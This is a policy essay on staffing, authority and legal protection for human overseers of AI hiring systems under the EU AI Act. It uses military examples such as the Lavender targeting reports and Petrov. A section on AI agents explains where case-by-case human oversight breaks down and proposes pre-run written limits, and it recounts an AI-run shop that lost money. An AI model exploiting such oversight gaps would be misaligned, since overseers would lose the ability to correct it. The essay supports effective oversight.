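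Managers have a good reason for wanting some control. Recruiters can be biased too, as the Joint Research Centre's study found, and if nobody could overrule a recruiter, nobody could correct a prejudiced one. Military practice suggests a sensible compromise in which a superior who has read the application may take over the decision and answer for it, but may not tell recruiters in advance to agree with the software. The Act does not draw this line, but drawing it would let the firm keep its right to manage while leaving overseers enough authority to do their work.

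### Four arrangements

In the forklift driver example, the software has ranked the driver near the bottom. It is Thursday afternoon, and the firm will finalise its interview list at noon on Friday. The firm could have organised oversight of the software in any of four ways.

| Who oversees the ranking | What happens if nobody else acts by Friday | Does this plausibly satisfy Article 26(2)? |
|---|---|---|
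| A junior reviewer who may only flag a problem | The firm rejects the driver despite the flag | Not without someone who must answer the flag |
| A reviewer whose overrides need a manager's approval | The firm rejects the driver while the request waits | Possibly, if the manager decides on the merits and in time |
| A reviewer whose decision stands | The firm interviews the driver | Yes, as far as authority over individual rankings is concerned |
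| A senior manager with formal power who never sees a case | The firm rejects the driver, and nobody has objected | No, if this is the only overseer |

The firm could cite Gaube and colleagues as some support for treating the junior reviewer as an overseer, because they count flagging a case and escalating a decision as forms of intervention. But they add that intervening requires the control or causal influence to carry the action out. A reviewer whose flags nobody has to answer lacks that influence, so the firm has not given anyone authority. If the head of recruitment must answer every flag before the list closes, the two employees together may satisfy the Act, but the head of recruitment is then also an overseer and needs the same competence, training and support.

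Requiring a manager's approval does not always stop people from overriding a system. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But the requirement makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing, and the software's ranking stands whenever the manager is on leave. The firm could instead let the recruiter's change take effect unless the manager reads the application and objects before noon on Friday. This is command by negation with a human subordinate, and it takes less of the manager's time than approving every change. If the firm keeps the approval rule, it should record how often managers refuse, because a firm that refuses nearly every request would have trouble convincing a court that its recruiters could overrule the software.

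Letting the reviewer's decision stand fits both Article 14(4) and the data protection guidelines best. The firm would still have to show that the reviewer had the competence, training and support to use this power, and someone would still need authority to stop the whole system. The main danger is that the reviewer is incompetent or prejudiced. The firm can deal with that by auditing a sample of decisions and letting a superior take over particular cases, as long as the superior reads those cases.

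The senior manager has the most formal authority but no occasion to use it. Under the data protection guidelines, a reviewer should consider the relevant data, and a manager who never opens an application cannot do that. Baum and Laux distinguish intervening before a decision takes effect from periodic review, which can only improve later decisions. A manager who studied the results every month and could suspend the software would be a reasonable second overseer, but would act too late to help the driver.

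These answers are uncertain, partly because no court has interpreted Article 26(2) and the draft European standard that Nannini and colleagues describe covers only the provider's duties. Regulators could also disagree about the wording. One could read "necessary authority" together with the firm's freedom to organise its resources and accept a rule requiring the manager's approval, especially in a small firm where the manager works close by. Another could rely on Article 14(4), which refers to the overseer's own ability to decide, and insist that the recruiter's decision take effect without approval.

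A firm that wants to be safe under either reading can put its delegation in writing and assign each power to a post. For example, the document could let recruiters with a current qualification change any rank and require depots to invite the applicants on the recruiters' list. The head of recruitment could reverse a change, but only after reading the application, and would have to sign the reversal and give a reason. Nobody could instruct recruiters to follow the ranking as a general rule. A depot manager who still invited the software's original top 20 would be breaking a company rule, and the recruiter could cite it when the driver complains.

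## Support: time, information and enough people

A recruiter may hold a current qualification and written authority to change any ranking, yet have only two hours to review 300 new applications. That leaves 24 seconds for each, which is enough to look at a name and a score but not to read a CV, so the software's ranking will stand in almost every case.

Article 26(2) names support separately from competence, training and authority, which makes practical sense because competent recruiters can still run short of time. Over a weekend, one popular job advert can bring in enough applications to use up the time they have for checking. Recruiters also cannot supply their own support, because the employer decides how many people do the work and what else they have to do.

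Gaube and colleagues count the work environment, the available time and resources, and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors that affect oversight. For the logistics firm's recruiters, support would include:

- enough time per decision to read the evidence and reach a different conclusion from the software's;
- evidence that does not come from the software;
- a workload that leaves room for careful checking alongside their other duties;
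- relief, meaning a qualified colleague who takes over during breaks, illness and holidays;
- advice from someone who knows the law or the system better than they do.

A firm can easily lose independent evidence without noticing. Suppose the provider adds a feature that summarises each CV in three lines, and the recruiters start reading the summaries instead of the CVs to save time. The summary of the forklift driver's CV relies on the same faulty extraction as the score, so it leaves out the column with the twelve years' experience and seems to confirm the low rank.

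Overseers need relief even when they nominally have enough time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring is difficult to do well for long because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. An overseer will probably review the fortieth application of the afternoon less well than the fourth.

### Crews, analysts and lawyers

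Military units plan their staffing with a manning document, which lists the posts a unit must fill and the skills each one needs. Keeping a console staffed around the clock takes at least three people working eight hours a day with no days off, so a realistic crew is larger.

Ships divide their crews into watches, and the person going off watch briefs the one coming on. In 2017 two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, and 17 sailors died. Investigators listed fatigue among the problems, and the Navy then ordered its surface ships to adopt watch schedules that fit the body's daily rhythm.

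Intelligence staff provide evidence that does not depend on a single sensor. The Israeli army describes such an arrangement in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026). An analyst identifies a possible target from sources such as satellite images, intercepted communications and captured documents. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from officers of other professions.

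Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the many states that have joined the protocol to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The advisers also help decide how to teach troops the law. The article does not require a lawyer to approve each attack, and the commander still makes the decision. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both employ military lawyers who advise commanders.

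The recruiters need something similar on a small scale. If a low score seems to depend on a career break, they should be able to get advice about discrimination from the compliance officer or an employment lawyer before the interview list closes at noon on Friday, because later advice would not help that applicant.

### Twenty seconds per target

Critics of the Israeli army argue that its officers approved targets in Gaza without the time or evidence to judge them. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds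 on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The investigation put the system's error rate at about 10%.

Such a check could catch very few errors. If the system had mistaken a male teacher for a militant, for example, the check would not have revealed the mistake.

The 20 seconds is one officer's account of their own practice. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes the officer more fully, including a mention of doing "dozens of them every day". Four dozen targets at 20 seconds each take 16 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain the haste, unless other duties filled the rest of the day. Pressure from superiors may explain more of it. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, sources told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a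 legal adviser would sign it off. The sources said that superiors constantly demanded more targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

The army rejects this account. The IDF's *Response as Sent to the Guardian* calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denies that it is a list of people the army may attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently. Tara John's CNN report *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* says the army did not dispute that the tool exists. The army's longer statement adds that nobody may identify a target from Lavender alone, and that each strike needs its own assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Neither statement says how long officers spent on each target or how many they rejected.

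The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender does, but their accounts of human review could both be accurate, because the army describes what its procedures require and the officer describes one person's experience. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These flaws make careful review more important, but they do not show how long reviews took.

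Later stages could make up for the analyst's 20-second check only if someone there rechecked the target's identity. The army's best argument is that a commander could still have stopped a bad strike after the analyst approved it. But a commander who weighs the military advantage of killing someone against the harm to civilians has to know who that person is, which the analyst was supposed to have established already.

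Approval is oversight only if the approver has a real chance to find a reason to refuse. Nobody can read the intelligence on a person in 20 seconds. If the officer's account is accurate, their approvals were not oversight, whatever the procedures required. Nobody outside the army knows how many others worked the same way. Publishing review times and rejection rates would settle much of the argument.

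Even if reviewers check each target carefully, there may be too many targets for them to handle. A former army chief said that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day during the 2021 Gaza operation with the help of another system, Habsora, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). Those figures count proposed targets rather than strikes, but each proposal needs a review. A team that used to receive about one proposal a week would now receive 100 a day.

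Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the broader accusation that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. He argues that examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about their total effect. His article is a polemic against the war, and the army denies its central claims about how it chooses targets, but the point about totals is sound. It also applies to hiring, where a single rejection rarely reveals a pattern of bias. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks, and both kinds need staff.

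Civilian organisations also mistake formal assignments for oversight. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams often assume that an organisational chart is enough to document human oversight. But a chart listing a firm's three recruiters does not show whether three people are enough to do the oversight.

### How many recruiters the firm needs

The number of overseers depends on four quantities:

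*overseers = (applications per day × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × productive hours per overseer)*

Suppose a firm receives 240 applications per working day and its rules require recruiters to read 40% of them, or 96. At five minutes each, the reviews take 480 minutes. Each recruiter has three productive hours a day, meaning hours left for reviewing after interviews, meetings and breaks. Dividing 480 minutes by 180 gives 2.7, so the firm needs three recruiters.

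The three have 540 minutes between them, an hour more than they need. If one review in ten needs a five-minute second reading by a colleague, those readings will take up 48 minutes of that hour.

The calculation also leaves out absences. If holidays, illness and training keep each recruiter away on 15% of working days, the firm needs 2.7 divided by 0.85, or about 3.2 recruiters. It should therefore qualify a fourth person, perhaps someone from another department who can step in.

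Now suppose the firm opens two depots and the number of applications doubles. The table leaves out second readings.

| | 240 applications a day | 480 applications a day |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to review | 96 | 192 |
| Minutes per review with three recruiters | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per review with one recruiter away | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Recruiters needed that day for five-minute reviews | 3 | 6 |

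The recruiters have the same qualifications, authority and written rules, but half as much time for each applicant. If managers check only whether the reviews are complete, they will not notice any change.

The firm can measure how much this matters by repeating its detection test at different speeds. If recruiters find nine of ten planted errors when they have five minutes per application, but only five when they have less than three, the extra work has made the oversight much worse. If they find nine at both speeds, five minutes was more than they needed. A trial is a better basis for setting the time per application than the manager's guess or the recruiters' own estimate.

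If each application turns out to need five minutes, the firm can add recruiters, postpone interviews or review fewer applications. At that pace, three recruiters can review only 108 of the 480 applications (22.5%). Reviewing only those would mean dropping checks that the firm's own rules require, and under the model rule only the compliance officer may allow that. Postponing interviews is often the better temporary solution, because a depot, unlike a missile crew, can usually wait another week.

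The calculation covers only reading individual applications. Somebody also has to compare results across posts, investigate unexplained cases and repeat the detection tests. If that takes six hours a week, the firm should budget those hours separately, because a busy recruiter will postpone this work first.

The Act sets no ratio of overseers to decisions. The EU's directive on platform work is more explicit and requires sufficient staff for oversight. Article 26(3) lets the firm organise its own resources, so it can choose how to find the hours. But if a calculation showed that overseers had two minutes for a five-minute task, it would be hard to argue that the firm had provided the "necessary" support.

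### Agents that do not wait for approval

The staffing formula assumes that each case stops until a person has dealt with it. AI agents plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Suppose the firm replaces its ranking software with an agent that reads applications, asks for missing documents, books interviews and sends rejections. If the agent takes eight steps for each of 240 applications a day, that makes 1,920 steps. Approving them at one minute each would take 32 hours, or 11 recruiters with three productive hours each, so the firm would be better off without the agent.

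Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act suits AI agents badly. Its drafters wrote it before agents were widely used, and it assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. They consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

The opening example is an office shop that the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and by the end of the month it had lost money. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An overseer asked to approve each small discount might have found every one acceptable.

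Baum and colleagues explain that the usual models of oversight were developed for systems with identifiable points where a person can step in. With an agent, checking every action defeats the purpose of using one, while checking patterns later may reveal the harm only after it has happened.

The Act may still be able to deal with agents, since Article 14 does not require anyone to watch every step. But its list of abilities fits agents less well, because an overseer can disregard an output only if they can see it before it takes effect. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents also fall outside these duties because they are not high-risk. The firm's agent would be high-risk, like the ranking software it replaces.

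Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent runs. The person responsible first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's rules, constraints and values and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. After the agent has run within those limits, the person inspects its logs and stated reasons and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues regard this as a supplement to intervention during the run, and argue that it is compatible with Article 14.

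For the logistics firm, the limits might bar the agent from rejecting anyone whose CV it could not read completely, and require it to refer any application that mentions a disability. The agent would also hold each rejection for two days so that recruiters could withdraw it. Without the delay, an inspection could find a wrong rejection only after the applicant had received it.

The work then needs fewer people on an ordinary day. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent refers 5% of applications, or 12 cases, to a recruiter. At ten minutes per case, they take two hours. If recruiters also inspect 20 complete case histories at nine minutes each, the total is five hours, which two recruiters can manage.

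On a bad day, the agent might refer 40% of applications because a software update has made it misread a common CV format. Those 96 cases would take 16 hours to review, but two recruiters have only six. The agent must stop and wait when nobody is free, and the firm needs trained people it can call in. If the agent runs at night, the firm must either put someone on call or let cases wait until morning.

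Written limits also mainly protect against problems that somebody has foreseen. A minimum price would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's shop from selling metal cubes at a loss, but few people would think to ban live fish. A human subordinate usually understands much of what a manager leaves unsaid, and the manager can ask questions to check. Baum and colleagues argue that neither an agent's understanding nor its answers are reliable in this way, so the firm has to put more in writing and then inspect real cases to find what it missed.

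The recruiters cannot do all of this alone. Writing the limits takes people who between them know the job, discrimination law and how the agent works. They need time to test their draft on past applications, and more time whenever the provider changes the agent. If the head of recruitment has to write the limits alone in two afternoons before launch, the firm has only moved the shortage of time to an earlier stage.

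## Overriding without penalty

A recruiter with enough skill, authority and time may still leave a wrong ranking alone because changing it could be bad for the recruiter. Suppose the recruiter moves the forklift driver up to tenth place and the depot hires the driver, who knocks over a shelf full of stock in the first week. The depot manager will want to know who changed the ranking, but nobody would have asked about it if the recruiter had left the driver near the bottom.

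### Four penalties

The most visible penalty is dismissal or formal discipline, and most of the relevant law concerns it.

An employer can also penalise overseers without dismissing them, by giving them a worse appraisal, a smaller bonus or no promotion. This can happen even if nobody mentions overrides. If a firm assesses recruiters on how fast they fill posts, for example, the time they spend on careful checks counts against them. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported a more direct example in November 2023. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation care. According to their reporting, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and those who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. The company said that the algorithm was only a guide and did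 not decide coverage, but a guide works much like an order if employees risk their jobs by departing from it.

The other two penalties are forms of blame. Managers can blame an overseer for an override that turns out badly, as with the shelf. They can also blame an overseer for accepting an output that turns out to be wrong, for example when a rejected applicant complains and they reply that a recruiter approved the list.

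Blaming people for both mistakes might seem fair, but in hiring one of them comes to light far more often. Suppose a bad override and a wrongly accepted ranking cost the firm the same. The firm would then want recruiters to override whenever the ranking is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose also that managers discover half of the bad overrides, because the person is at work in the depot, but only 2% of the wrongly accepted rankings, because rejected applicants go elsewhere. If managers blame recruiters equally for every mistake they discover, and *p* is the chance that the ranking is wrong, overriding is safer for the recruiter only when

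*0.02 × p > 0.5 × (1 − p)*

Suppose a manager penalises both mistakes equally but discovers 50% of wrong overrides and only 2% of wrongly accepted rankings. To minimise the risk of a penalty, a recruiter should override only when more than 96% sure that the ranking is wrong. A recruiter who is 90% sure would do better to accept it. The figures are invented, but they show how a manager who treats both mistakes alike can still discourage overrides. If audits of accepted rankings raised the 2% to 25%, the threshold would fall to 67%.

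The imbalance is smaller where the errors that overseers accept are later discovered. If the software misses a patient's bleeding, the patient will often return to hospital, and somebody will look at the scan again.

### Obeying and refusing orders

Armed forces punish disobedience far more severely than any employer can, but they also punish soldiers for obeying some illegal orders. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, courts are to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier on trial for carrying out an illegal order can plead obedience as a defence, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have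 known.

The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, has a similar rule for war crimes. It denies the defence if the order was "manifestly unlawful", and it puts every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity in that category. An Israeli court gave the best-known description of such an order in 1958, writing that its illegality flies above it like a black flag. In that case, border police had killed nearly 50 Arab citizens who were coming home from work and did not know about a new curfew.

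| The order is... | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| lawful | No offence | The soldier commits an offence |
| unlawful, but not obviously | The soldier usually has a defence | No offence, but a court decides this only afterwards |
| manifestly unlawful | The soldier can be guilty of the crime | The soldier has done what the law requires |

American courts-martial have convicted soldiers both for wrongly following orders and for wrongly refusing them. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and a court-martial convicted him of murder in 1971. Michael New, an Army specialist, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge even though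 his belief was sincere.

A soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful is therefore usually safer obeying it. Armies want this result because a unit cannot debate the legality of every movement. It also means the duty to refuse gives overseers very little protection in doubtful cases.

A computer's output is not an order, so a Patriot operator who disregards the computer's classification of an aircraft disobeys nobody, unless a commander has told the crew to follow it. The law on obedience affects overseers mainly through what their superiors tell them about the machine. A demand to approve targets faster is very hard to refuse on legal grounds, because no single cut in the time for each review is manifestly unlawful, even if the final pace makes real review impossible.

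The recruiters are in a similar position, with much lower stakes. An instruction to reject all women is obviously illegal, but it is less obvious that an instruction to follow the ranking until Christmas is illegal, even if the ranking disadvantages women.

### What happened to Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the Washington Post, he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also described "a funny feeling in my gut". The satellites had registered sunlight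 on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov's job included assessing the warning. He did not control any missiles, and he did not disobey an order to fire. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that a launch decision would have required confirmation from several other systems. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore too strong, but if he had confirmed the false warning, it would have reached Soviet leaders at a very tense time and left them only minutes to decide.

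Petrov said the army reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm, whereas popular accounts tend to say it punished him for his decision. The evidence comes mostly from interviews he gave years later. By his account, his commander, General Yury Votintsev, at first praised him and promised him a reward. Investigators then asked why he had not filled in the log, and he answered that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He received no reward. He thought that honouring him would have obliged the army to blame the influential people behind the faulty system. Some accounts add that the army moved him to a less sensitive post. He left the service the following year but denied that anyone had forced him out.

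The record therefore indicates that Petrov was reprimanded over paperwork and went unrewarded, but not that he was dismissed for overriding the computer. A rule against punishing overrides would not have protected him, because officially nobody punished him for one. An employer that resents an override can likewise punish a recruiter by finding fault with their timekeeping or notes. The logistics firm's model rule makes this easier because it requires a written record of each change. The firm should let recruiters complete a missing record by the end of the day instead of treating the gap as misconduct.

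Petrov also told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. He believed that another officer on that shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the Soviet Union received a correct report partly because he happened to be on duty.

### The nearest human

If Petrov had confirmed the false warning and his superiors had discovered the mistake in time, they could have blamed him for that too. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, names this position after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the human.

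One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the panel did not directly indicate the valve's position.

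A more recent case is harder to judge. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her inattention was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of its drivers and its failure to prevent them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

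Vasquez was partly at fault, because watching the road was her job and she was not doing it. But Uber had designed a job in which a person watched a car drive itself for hours and had to react within seconds, and she was the only one convicted. Elish's idea applies when someone's share of the blame is much bigger than their share of the control, even if they did something wrong.

The AI Act places its oversight duties and fines on organisations, so a regulator would pursue the logistics firm rather than a recruiter. But Article 26(2) requires the firm to assign oversight to someone, which gives managers a convenient person to blame. They could blame a recruiter for approving a list of 120 applicants even if the recruiter had time to read only 50 of their applications.

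Protecting only overrides would leave this problem in place and could make oversight worse. If the firm might discipline recruiters for accepting a wrong score, but never for changing a right one, they would have a good reason to change too many. An overseer needs the same protection when accepting a score as when overriding it.

### Protection in civilian law

The AI Act contains no express protection for a person who overrides a system. Article 14(4) covers the ability to override but sets no rule on what an employer may do to someone who uses it, even in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 26(2) does not mention dismissal, discipline or pay either.

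#### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, another EU law from 2024, has the protection that the Act lacks. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise people's work through an app. In the text on EUR-Lex, Article 10(2) requires the staff who oversee automated decisions about those people to have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also gives these staff "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. In its *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also reads the article as special protection for oversight staff.

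Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a courier for being late, and an employee restores the account because a road was closed. The directive forbids the platform to punish the employee for that. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to include a lost bonus or a deliberately bad appraisal. The protection applies only "where they exercise their functions", and an employee who restores a friend's account as a favour is hardly exercising an oversight function.

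The directive gives overseers less help than it gives couriers in proving why they were dismissed. If couriers claim that a platform dismissed them for using their rights and establish facts that suggest this, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had other grounds. Article 10(2) contains no such rule for the office employee who restored the account, so that employee must rely on national law for any similar help.

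All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to adopt the directive, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted only three complete laws and eight countries that had not published a draft.

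Germany was one of the eight. dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, the German labour ministry said government departments were still coordinating and a draft would follow soon. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

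A fine on Germany would not help an overseer in Berlin this month. A directive binds states, so an employee generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a protection that contradicts that law. Most overseers at private platforms therefore cannot yet enforce the right in Article 10(2) directly. The logistics firm's recruiters would not have this right anyway, because the firm hires its own warehouse staff and is not a platform.

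#### Data protection officers

The GDPR protects another kind of internal critic. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. Article 38(3) bars the organisation from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing those tasks. In their 2017 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities interpret penalties widely to include a delayed promotion, a refused benefit and even the threat of either.

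The Court of Justice has limited this protection. In a 2022 case involving the German engineering company Leistritz, it allowed Germany to protect these officers more strongly than the regulation does. But it added that national protection may not prevent an organisation from removing an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or does not fulfil the role properly.

A data protection officer only advises, so if the officer objects to a new database, the directors can still build it. A recruiter who changes a ranking directly affects who gets an interview, and a bad change harms the firm immediately. This difference is a reason to give overseers slightly narrower protection than the officer has, but not to deny them protection altogether.

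#### Whistleblowers

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* shows. The directive forbids many kinds of retaliation, including negative appraisals and withheld promotions. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if they were wrong. If someone suffers a disadvantage after reporting, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment.

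This is much stronger than anything the Act gives overseers, but it protects reporting, not overriding. Moving the forklift driver up the ranking is not a report, but telling the compliance officer that the depot manager forbids all changes may count as reporting an infringement, and the firm is not allowed to retaliate for that. The firm could still claim that it was punishing the recruiter for the change of rank, but it would have to show that the report was not the real reason. Recruiters who report an unexplained pattern as well as correcting individual ranks therefore gain some indirect protection.

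Timing reduces the value of this protection. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that the protection would cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that reporters had no automatic legal protection against retaliation before then. That date has passed, but Article 26(2) will not apply to recruitment until December 2027. Until it does, a firm that gives its overseers no authority is not infringing the article, so there is no breach of it to report.

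The European Commission's reporting channel will rarely suit the recruiters either. According to the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, it serves people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models or of systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. An employee of an ordinary deployer would normally report through the firm's internal channel or to a national authority.

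#### Ordinary employment law

Ordinary dismissal law protects overseers as it does other employees. In Germany, after an employee's first six months, an employer with more than ten employees needs a reason connected with the person, their conduct or the business to dismiss them, and must usually give a warning before dismissing someone for misconduct. A single honest mistake about a candidate would rarely justify dismissal. Rules differ in other countries, and these laws protect far less against a low bonus than against dismissal.

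German law also forbids employers from disadvantaging an employee for exercising rights in a permissible way. A recruiter could argue that written authority to change ranks is such a right. The firm would reply that the authority belongs to the job and exists for the firm's benefit. It is unclear which side would win.

Equality law is more promising when an override concerns discrimination. In a Belgian case that the Court of Justice decided in 2019, the manager of a clothing shop wanted to hire a pregnant applicant, but the company refused because of the pregnancy. The manager objected that this was illegal. The applicant complained, and the company later dismissed the manager. The court held that national law may not limit protection against retaliation to formal witnesses in a discrimination complaint. A recruiter who defends an applicant because a score seems to depend on sex might rely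 on the same principle, but a recruiter who overrides a score because the system misread a two-column CV could not.

### Does the Act imply a protection?

An overseer's lawyer could still try to derive a protection from the Act itself:

1. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority.
2. Authority that an employer punishes people for using is not authority.
3. Therefore the Act forbids employers to punish overrides.

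The first premise is sound, within limits. The authority has to be "necessary", so it covers only the tasks the firm has assigned. A warehouse recruiter who changes the ranking for a finance director's post is acting outside that authority.

The second premise is too broad. Judges, surgeons and military officers all have authority, and all of them can face discipline for misusing it. The premise also confuses having authority with being free from penalty for using it. If everyone in the firm acts on the recruiter's new ranking, the driver gets the interview, and the recruiter later loses a bonus over it, the recruiter still had formal authority over that ranking.

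A narrower version survives both objections. If an employer penalises people for overriding at all, however good their reasons, they will soon stop, and their power to override will exist only in the job description. Because Article 14 aims at systems that people can oversee effectively, it would be strange to read "necessary authority" as a power that no sensible employee would use. On this reading, a target of 98% agreement with the ranking would fail the requirement, as would a manager's announcement that anyone who changes a rank is personally responsible for the hire.

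The requirement of "necessary support" leads to the same result through a less strained reading. An overseer can have formal authority but lack support because the employer makes it dangerous to use that authority. A lawyer should probably rely on both "authority" and "support".

Even if a firm breaches Article 26(2) by punishing careful overrides, the breach does not automatically void the dismissal or entitle the recruiter to sue. The Act relies mainly on public authorities to enforce the deployer's duty, though EU regulations can sometimes support private claims. In 2002, for example, the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor that ignored an EU regulation on the quality of grapes. An employee's claim for reinstatement under the AI Act would go well beyond that. More realistically, the employee could use the Act in an ordinary dismissal case, arguing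 that a firm cannot have good cause to dismiss someone for doing what the law required it to let them do.

The firm's best reply is based on the Platform Work Directive, which the European Parliament approved in the spring of 2024, as it did the AI Act. The Directive expressly protects overseers from being penalised for overriding a system, and it does so next to the words "competence, training and authority". The AI Act uses almost the same words without that protection, so a court could easily infer that the legislature left it out on purpose.

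That inference is weaker than it seems, because the two laws rest on different powers. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and the treaty excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons" from that power. The directive uses the EU's power over working conditions. The drafters of the Act may therefore have left out protection against dismissal because it did not belong in this kind of law. But the same exclusion also gives a court a reason not to read that protection into the Act.

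A deployer that penalises overriding as a matter of policy probably breaches Article 26(2), but one that disciplines a single recruiter for a careless change probably does not. No court has ruled on either question, and a recruiter would be unwise to risk a job on this argument alone. The Act leaves member states free to give workers more favourable protection where employers use AI, so a national parliament could copy the sentence from the directive into its own law.

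### Where a good-faith line could run

The logistics firm can adopt its own protection for recruiters who override the ranking, without waiting for legislation. But it has a legitimate interest in correcting careless overrides, which can keep other applicants from getting an interview. A promise never to discipline anyone for an override would also protect a recruiter who moves relatives up the list.

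EU law on reporting air safety incidents describes a "just culture", in which employers do not punish staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but do not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. The law's protections mainly cover incident reports, but a firm can apply the same idea to the decisions themselves.

For the recruiters, the rule might read as follows: *The firm will not penalise you for changing or accepting a rank if you made the checks our rules require, had an honest reason connected with the job, and acted within your written authority. This applies even if the decision turns out to be wrong.*

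| What the recruiter did | What the firm may do |
|---|---|
| Moved a driver up because of a licence that later proved to be forged | Improve its licence checks |
| Read an application properly and accepted a score that was wrong | Use the case in training |
| Made the same honest mistake again after feedback | Retrain and retest the recruiter, and have a colleague check the work until then |
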